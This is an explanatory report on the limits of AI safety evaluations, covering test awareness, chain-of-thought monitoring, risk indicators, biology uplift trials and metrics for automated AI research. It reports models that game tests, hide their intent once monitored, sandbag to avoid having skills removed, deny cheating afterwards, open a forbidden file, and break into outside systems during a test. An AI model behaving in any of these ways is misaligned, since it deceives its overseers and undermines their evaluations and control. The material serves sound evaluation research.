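Researchers can ask a model whether a conversation is a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it considers the question without being asked.

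Researchers usually check whether a model is cheating on a test by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that planned to subvert a task and wrote "Let's hack". A second model that read this reasoning could flag the misbehaviour. But when OpenAI penalised such thoughts during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent, which made its chain of thought a worse indicator. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

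Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such training. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. By contrast, MIRI cites Thaman's finding that 72 percent of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. The two studies used different models and tasks, and some newer models decide for each action how much reasoning to write. If a model writes that it suspects a test, this is fairly good evidence of awareness, but it may also recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

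A model's written reasoning can also fail to predict what it does next. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs because copying them would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the file in its next action.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not reliable either. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them. When AISI asked models about their own conduct, the models did not consistently admit attempts to cheat. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

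### Sandbagging

Models can also hide their abilities. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow an instruction to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on other questions. Later that year, Apollo Research tested whether models would underperform without such an instruction. It gave them an arithmetic test and a document stating that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 to 34 percent. Because the document supplied the motive, the experiment shows that models can underperform deliberately, but not how often they do so in ordinary tests.

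Sandbagging is harder to detect than cheating because its wrong answers look like lack of ability. Careless sandbagging can still be detected if it produces a score well below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer is below one in a thousand. A model that scores this low probably knew which answers to avoid. But a model that aimed for 25 correct answers would look the same as one that was guessing.

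Testers can also train a model briefly on correct answers. If the model already has the skill, its score should rise much faster than if it were learning from scratch. In 2025, AISI and other researchers staged a contest in which one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models, but could not do so reliably. Training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so testers could wrongly conclude that those models had been hiding abilities.

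### Realistic tests, real usage and internal activations

After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union added road tests to its approval procedure for new cars. AI testers can likewise remove signs that reveal a test. For example, CheatBench usually leaves its rules implicit, partly because a list of forbidden actions suggests that someone is checking for them. But some scenarios are hard to make convincing, such as one where a model finds proof of a crime within minutes of starting work. Models may also learn to recognise any signs that remain.

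Realistic tests can also be dangerous, because they often give a model working tools and network access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a safety test in July 2026. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to examine models before release, which makes careful test design harder.

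Another approach is to compare test results with real usage. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its programming agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks taken from real work should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, but a model may still notice differences between the simulation and the original. If Astra noticed more often than Sol, the comparison would exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some behaviour OpenAI presents as good news could be a warning sign.

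Records of actual use avoid the problem of simulation, but they are available only once people are using the model, and they contain few examples of the rare, high-stakes situations that safety tests try to create.

Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They record activations for known tests and for ordinary requests, then fit a formula, called a probe, that separates the two groups. The probe can detect a difference even when the model writes nothing about being tested. But if all the tests were longer or more formal than the ordinary requests, the probe might be detecting length or formality instead of awareness.

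To check whether the internal pattern affects behaviour, researchers can suppress it and run the test again, much like disabling the part of Volkswagen's software that recognised the laboratory. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that recognising the tests had improved its results. Suppression may leave some awareness in place, and it may disturb other abilities. It also requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give to outside testers.

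## Test scores as indicators of misuse risk

A model's test score is weak evidence of how much harm it will do, even when the model neither cheats nor hides its abilities. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of a set of hacking puzzles. To estimate the probability of harm from that score, we have to assume that the model can do the same outside the test, that criminals can get access to it and want to use it, that its help makes them more likely to succeed, and that a successful attack causes a certain amount of damage. The score is evidence only about what the model can do, so evidence for the other assumptions has to come from uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without AI help, or from crime statistics and expert judgement.

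### Key risk indicators

A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity that an organisation uses as a stand-in for the level of a risk. A bank can't observe how likely it is to lose money through fraud or error, so it tracks failed trades, staff turnover and computer outages. Managers step in when one of these passes a set limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses unplanned reactor shutdowns in a similar way.

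*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI company could first state how much risk it accepts, as a probability and severity of harm. The company would then pair each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. In an invented example, if a model solves more than 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, the company's filters must stop 99 percent of hacking requests. If they can't, the company pauses development or release until they can.

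Most AI companies have adopted only part of this scheme. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

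Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it accepts, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without defining them. The criteria come from a framework proposed by members of the researchers' own organisation, the non-profit SaferAI. The scores cover only what companies had put in writing, and some companies have since revised their policies.

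The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. But they may express the estimate in words such as "moderate" and define acceptable risk mainly by what a model can do, so a company can follow the Code without calculating a numerical probability.

### What a capability threshold leaves out

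Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that company policies limit capability, which is a source of risk, rather than risk itself. They contrast this with American aviation guidance, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That limit specifies both how bad the event is and how often it may happen, while capability thresholds usually specify neither.

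The difference matters because two equally capable models can pose very different risks. For example, anyone might be able to download one model and remove its safeguards, while the other is available only to customers whose identity the company has checked. A company that has never estimated the risk also can't say how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are enough.

Capability thresholds are more practical than risk thresholds because a company can test whether a model solves certain tasks, but not whether it will cause a billion dollars of damage next year. Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies use risk estimates to choose their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. This seems sensible, but someone still has to estimate the risk at each level of capability.

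Companies can postpone that problem by comparing models with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, gives the example of checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer has already evaluated. If it does, the new model is probably no more dangerous than the old one. But any mistake in assessing the old model carries over to the new one.

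### From benchmark scores to expected damage

Murray and colleagues' method, published in December 2025, is an attempt to estimate the risk at each level of capability. It has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, such as a criminal gang attacking small businesses with ransomware. Combining the researchers' lists of attackers, targets and types of attack would give 560 scenarios, so they model only a few of the most plausible and representative.
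2. Break the scenario into parts: the number of attackers, how often each of them tries, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage if they all do.
3. Estimate a baseline for every part without AI, using past incidents and statistics.
4. Choose a key risk indicator for each part. This is usually a benchmark whose tasks can be ranked by difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if a given task were the hardest that a model could reliably solve, and repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
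6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer picks a value for each part at random from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to get a range of results.

In the fifth step, experts give their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss and revise their answers. The researchers prefer benchmarks to uplift studies because uplift studies are expensive and their results apply only to the models tested.

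They also checked whether a reviewer would notice bad baseline figures. They falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and concerned attacks without AI, for which there is a historical record. Experts have much less evidence when they estimate how a model that doesn't exist yet would change those figures.

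### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year. Four percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $250,000. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.04 × $250,000, or $10 million a year. The groups then get access to a model that scores 60 percent on a hacking benchmark, and experts estimate what would change.

| | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, 90% range |
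|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 80 to 180 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 | 7.5 to 30 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | 3% to 12% |
| Damage per success | $250,000 | $250,000 | $125,000 to $500,000 |
| Damage per year | $10 million | $27 million | $8 million to $96 million |

The bottom right figure is what a simulation would give if the four estimates were independent and each followed a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). In about one run in ten, the damage is below the baseline of $10 million, so the experts' estimates don't settle whether the model increases the damage.

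A more precise benchmark would barely narrow this range, because almost all the uncertainty is about how much damage a given score implies. Suppose a model that scored zero would leave the damage at $10 million, and each additional point raises the best guess by the same percentage. If the model's true score were 55 percent instead of 60, the best guess would be about $25 million, and if it were 65 percent, about $29 million.

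The range is even wider if the errors are correlated, as they would be if experts who overrate AI's help with one part of an attack also overrate its help with other parts. The damage would be about $2 million with all four values at the low end and $324 million with all four at the high end. Murray and colleagues partly account for this correlation by taking all the values in each run from the same expert.

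### How far the experts disagreed

SaferAI first tried the idea on a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a gang was to create and install working malware on a large company's systems. From a baseline of 25 percent, the experts' estimates implied a rise to 30 to 35 percent with the models then available, and to 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve even the hardest tasks in Cybench. The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question.

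The full method was harder to carry out. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, invited 43 experts, and nine accepted. Each scenario required 50 estimates per expert per round, so the nine covered only one, a ransomware attack on smaller businesses. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The experts were therefore least certain about the most capable models, for which a risk estimate would be most useful.

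For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. Both people and Claude assessed the ransomware scenario, and the human experts' estimates implied an increase in total risk that could be more than ten times the increase implied by Claude's. Across all nine scenarios, the results suggested that the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven and lowered it in two. The decreases were partly an artefact, because Claude sometimes gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

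They argue that numbers are still better than adjectives, because a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage can turn out to be wrong, while a "significant" increase can mean almost anything. Numbers also show which part of a scenario experts disagree about. Both points are reasonable, but they support using the method to organise research more than using it to decide whether to release a model.

An error in the benchmark scores would affect every scenario. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model is sandbagging, all the risk estimates will be too low. Cheating raises the estimates, and one of the study's two benchmarks was Cybench, the subject of the Dreadnode audit. Taken at face value, Claude Opus 4.6's near-perfect score puts it at the top of the Cybench scale, a level that was hypothetical when the experts made their estimates.

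### Virology questions and laboratory work

Biology is one of the few fields where test scores can be compared with what people can do with a model's help. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent. These scores alone do not show that o3 would help someone more than an expert would.

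Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The staff who judged the results did not know each participant's group.

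The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). On one core task, growing cells, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it. That gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the other tasks, even when they didn't finish.

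Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chances or lowering them by about a quarter, although the probability that AI helped was about 85 percent under the statistical model.

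Several things may explain why high test scores did not reliably lead to more success, as can also happen with surrogate endpoints in medicine. The test questions came from experts, who know what to ask, while a novice may not notice a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect materials for one of the tasks, and 40 percent of participants with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts think this kind of tacit knowledge makes AI uplift in biology hard to quantify.

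### What the trial can and cannot show

The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

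The conditions also differed from those a real attacker would face. Participants had an easier job in some ways, because they worked in a fully equipped laboratory and never had to buy materials or combine the separate tasks. But they had only eight weeks and could not ask an expert for help. Most also used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and only further trials can show how much newer models help.

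The trial also tested the kind of expert judgement that quantitative risk models depend on. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. At 27 percent, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks, but only four did. The forecasters overestimated both how easy the work was for beginners and how many would succeed with AI. This is a reason to be wary of similar estimates about attacks that nobody can test by experiment.

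### From uplift to expected deaths

A trial result still doesn't measure how many people would try to cause harm. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had earlier worked out what a much more worrying result would imply. He assumed that AI enables an additional 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. He then estimated how many people could make such a virus without being stopped, how many of them would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

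| | Without this AI help | With it | 90% range with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus without being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 | 206,000 to 4.9 million |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. This is because most of the people AI would add have no doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti considers them less likely to try than people who have one. His estimates assume that nobody adds further safeguards. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the work, and their estimates of expected deaths ranged from 550 to 250,000 a year, with a median of 8,000. Their agreement with Righetti is only limited evidence that he is right, because they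 used his model and had seen his reasoning.

The Hong trial did not find an increase like the one Righetti assumed, but it did not clearly exclude one. At the top of the confidence interval for its main result, people with AI would succeed 2.6 times as often as people without it. That would raise the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent, or by roughly ten percentage points. This comparison is rough because the participants and tasks differed from those in Righetti's scenario.

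### Concordia AI's risk index

Combining test scores into an index takes much less work than estimating deaths or damage. In 2025 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched a platform that monitors models from 15 developers. It gives each model a Risk Index in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index combines tests of what a model can do with tests of its safety, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index recorded rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control.

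A 38 percent increase in the index does not mean that a biological attack has become 38 percent more likely, because the index does not estimate how many people would attempt one or how much damage they would do. Combining capability and safety in one number can also give very different models the same score. Suppose an index multiplies a capability score by the share of harmful requests that a model answers. A model with a capability score of 90 that answers 20 percent of them gets 18, and so does a model with a score of 30 that answers 60 percent. If someone finds a way around both models' refusals, the first model's index rises to 90 and the second's to only 30.

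OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low Risk Indices. Yet GPT-5 had the best score on a test of understanding DNA and protein sequences, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 outperformed experts on a test about cloning experiments. The models' low indices depend on safeguards that an attacker might get past.

The safety tests also give conflicting results. On one benchmark, 40 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of harmful biology requests, but on another only 15 percent of models did. Combining the tests into a single score hides this difference.

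Averages can also mislead when an attack needs several steps. If a model's help gives an attacker a 50 percent chance of completing each of two steps, the chance of completing both is 25 percent. If the chances are 90 and 10 percent, the average is the same, but the chance of completing both is 9 percent. An index can still show whether models are improving on the same tests, and Concordia AI applies its tests to all 15 developers in the same way.

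### When developers test their own models

Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but they have a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, because crossing a threshold can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release. The easiest way to stay below a threshold is to put little effort into getting the model to perform well. A tester can give the model fewer attempts, simpler tools or less careful instructions, and each choice may be defensible on its own. Changing the harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points, so a developer that wanted a low score could reduce it considerably through such choices.

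Uplift trials can be gamed in a similar way. If a policy requires new safeguards only after a trial finds a statistically significant effect, a small trial will usually not trigger them. Even with 153 participants, the Hong trial would have missed a doubling of the odds almost two-thirds of the time. A company could run a smaller trial and truthfully report that it found no significant uplift.

Developers also write the policies that set the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation, and that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy. The threat of a fine makes a clear promise more binding, but also gives companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer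 words.

Outside testing reduces these problems only if the testers can choose what they examine. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that companies often define the scope of outside biological testing themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on the results.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but said it could no longer rule this out. Under such a rule, weak or inconclusive tests lead to more safeguards instead of fewer, which reverses the usual incentive. But Anthropic itself decided how much evidence would be enough to rule the danger out.

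## Indicators of how far AI research is automated

AI companies' safety policies also set thresholds for how much a model can help to build its successors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites several. Anthropic's threshold is progress fast enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model is as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. These thresholds are harder to test for than knowledge of virology, which can be measured with an exam, because whether a model has crossed one depends on how a whole company works.

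AI that speeds up AI research could bring forward both the technology's benefits and its dangers. Safety research might not speed up as much as other research, because it is harder to tell whether a model has become safer than whether it has become better at programming. Governments and workers would also have less time to adapt.

Even insiders disagree about how fast AI research is being automated. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report first drafted mainly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions about AI timelines from the same data. The evaluator for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw a good deal of private evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers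 at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain.

### Extent, pace and oversight

The extent of automation is the share of research work that AI does. It can rise a long way without much effect on the pace of progress, because the remaining human work holds everything else up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that describes this:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

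Here p is the share of a project's original time that went into the work AI now does, and s is how many times faster AI does it. If AI does its part almost instantly, the speed-up depends only on p.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Raising the automated share from 25 to 30 percent makes the project about 7 percent faster, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent doubles its speed. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could therefore speed up progress dramatically while barely changing an indicator of how much is automated. The formula also leaves out competition for chips. Experiments still take time to run, no matter how quickly AI writes the code.

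Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap if agents produce more code than people can review, or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. It can also narrow the gap, since agents leave extensive logs and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept.

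### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. The table groups them by type and gives one weakness of each.

| Type | What to measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's results on research tasks | Real research has vaguer goals and messier feedback |
| Experimental | AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
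| Experimental | Share of planted sabotage that oversight systems catch | It doesn't show whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Experimental | Deception, sabotage and reward hacking in tests | Models may recognise the tests |
| Experimental | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Larger training runs can also cause efficiency gains |
| Survey | Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Estimates are subjective |
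| Survey | AI's part in major decisions | Staff may play it down |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | Software misses thinking away from the screen |
| Operational | Defects in AI-generated work | Nobody counts the defects that reviewers miss |
| Operational | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Successful concealment lowers the count |
| Organisational | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Headcount can rise until automation is nearly complete |
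| Organisational | How compute is divided between activities | Customer demand also changes the division |
| Organisational | Compute as a share of research spending | Larger training runs raise it too |
| Organisational | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from written rules |

Most of these are lagging indicators, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Tests of research ability give earlier warning, but it is hard to say what they imply for a company's actual work. For example, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient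 the original program was and does not carry over to real training runs.

Tests of research judgement are harder to design. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model won 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, chosen because the researcher's next step had been a good one, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Because a model's score depends heavily on which moments Anthropic picks, the rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence than either figure alone.

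### Surveys of staff

Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1 percent.

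Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also thought that contacting only the employees with worrying answers could have biased the result, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured them. The survey's framing may also have biased the result, since its key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

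METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of science. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only had the original report. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "<1% chance".

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff about their productivity. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction matters because people also use Claude for work nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Counting those four years as time saved would overstate the gain, since Anthropic would probably never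 have paid anyone to do the work.

### Compute as a share of spending

The capital share of research spending is the cost of compute divided by all spending on research, including salaries. As AI takes over work from people, a larger share of this spending should go to compute. Companies already keep the necessary accounts, so this is one of the easier metrics to collect.

Suppose a company spends $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff, a capital share of 80 percent. If it starts a much larger training run and doubles its compute spending, the share rises to 89 percent with no additional automation. If it instead replaces half its staff with agents that use $100 million of compute, the share also rises to 89 percent. Chip prices and researchers' salaries affect the figure too. Chan and colleagues suggest also looking at how the company divides its compute, since a shift towards running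 agents internally, unlike a shift towards training, would point to automation.

### Counting defects and subversion

To measure whether oversight keeps up, a company could randomly sample AI-generated code and analyses and record each defect, its severity, when it was found and what kind of review the work had received. If defects increase under the same level of review, the work probably needs more oversight.

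Reviewers find only some defects, so a company that reviews its code less carefully will find fewer, at least at first, and its record will appear to improve. The newest code also tends to look cleanest because its faults have had the least time to show up. Existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones, and much of the code has both human and AI authors. For scientific work, experts may disagree about what counts as a defect.

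The same weakness is more serious in counts of subversion, because an AI system that sabotages an experiment may also try to hide it. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at subversion | 100 | 200 |
| Share detected | 80% | 30% |
| Incidents counted | 80 | 60 |

The number of sabotage attempts by AI systems that a company detects can fall from 80 to 60 while the actual number doubles from 100 to 200. The company could correct for this by planting its own sabotage and measuring how much of it the monitors catch. With a detection rate of 30 percent, 60 incidents imply 200 attempts. But if planted sabotage is easier to spot than real sabotage and the monitors catch 60 percent of it, the company will estimate 100 attempts and conclude that nothing has changed. It also has to distinguish sabotage from misunderstood instructions, which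 can look the same in a log.

According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor checked the agents' actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the billion or more that month. That rate could fall because agents behave better, because the monitor misses more, or because agents take more small and harmless steps.

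A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and people see about 50 of those. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the system flags one or two transcripts in a thousand, so a person looks at roughly one in every one to two million. This may be enough if the automated checks pick the right transcripts for people to review, but readers can't tell from the published counts whether they do.

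### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This may be an underestimate, because Anthropic cannot attribute every line and some of the code not credited to Claude is also machine-generated. But Claude's share of the code is weak evidence of the code's value or of who decided what to build. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

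In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.

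Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 percent in March.) More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. Anthropic derived the index by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records. A new model might rate the same records differently, and staff might write more about Claude as they use it more. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists.

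The choice of level can determine whether a threshold has been passed. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research. Anthropic is far past that threshold if "substantially" means AL3, but about halfway to it if it means AL4.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of that length was 35 percent, so agents completed fewer than one in five without help. The intervention rate is useful because it measures human work that the success rate leaves out, although it would also fall if people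 stopped checking.

Anthropic has also reported in a system card that it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is compatible with its other figures. If writing code used to take half of a project's time and is now eight times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. The company has found that human code review is now a bottleneck.

### Testing the claims against trials and finished software

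METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 that compared how much developers thought AI sped up their work with its measured effect. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. They took 19 percent longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

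The developers had therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, the fourfold gain they reported would really be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor with much better models and different work, but Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason to think that its own poll result was somewhat too high.

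METR began a follow-up later in 2025 and reported in February 2026 that returning developers were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 percent faster. Neither estimate clearly ruled out zero effect. The trial had become harder to run because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR decided to change the design because finding people willing to work without AI gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

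Output counts avoid this problem but are easier to inflate. He and colleagues studied a firm with a "2x" mandate, where pull requests (proposed changes to the code) rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. A real gain in output could produce that increase, but engineers can also meet such a target by splitting one change into two. Counts of finished software are harder to inflate this way. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

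| What was measured | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times |
| Output, as Anthropic's research staff estimated it | 4 times |
| Coding activity (Demirer and colleagues) | Up to 2.8 times |
| Pull requests at one firm (He and colleagues) | 2.09 times |
| Software releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's overall progress | No sustained doubling |

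The figures come from different organisations, periods and models, so they can't be used to calculate how much progress a given amount of code produces. But Demirer and colleagues measured activity and releases in the same study, and found a gain of 180 percent in activity and 30 percent in releases. Some of the extra code may prove useful later, or improve software in ways that don't need a new release. Until someone shows that it does, the increase in code or pull requests is best treated as an upper estimate of the gain in productivity.

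### Reasons to overstate and to understate

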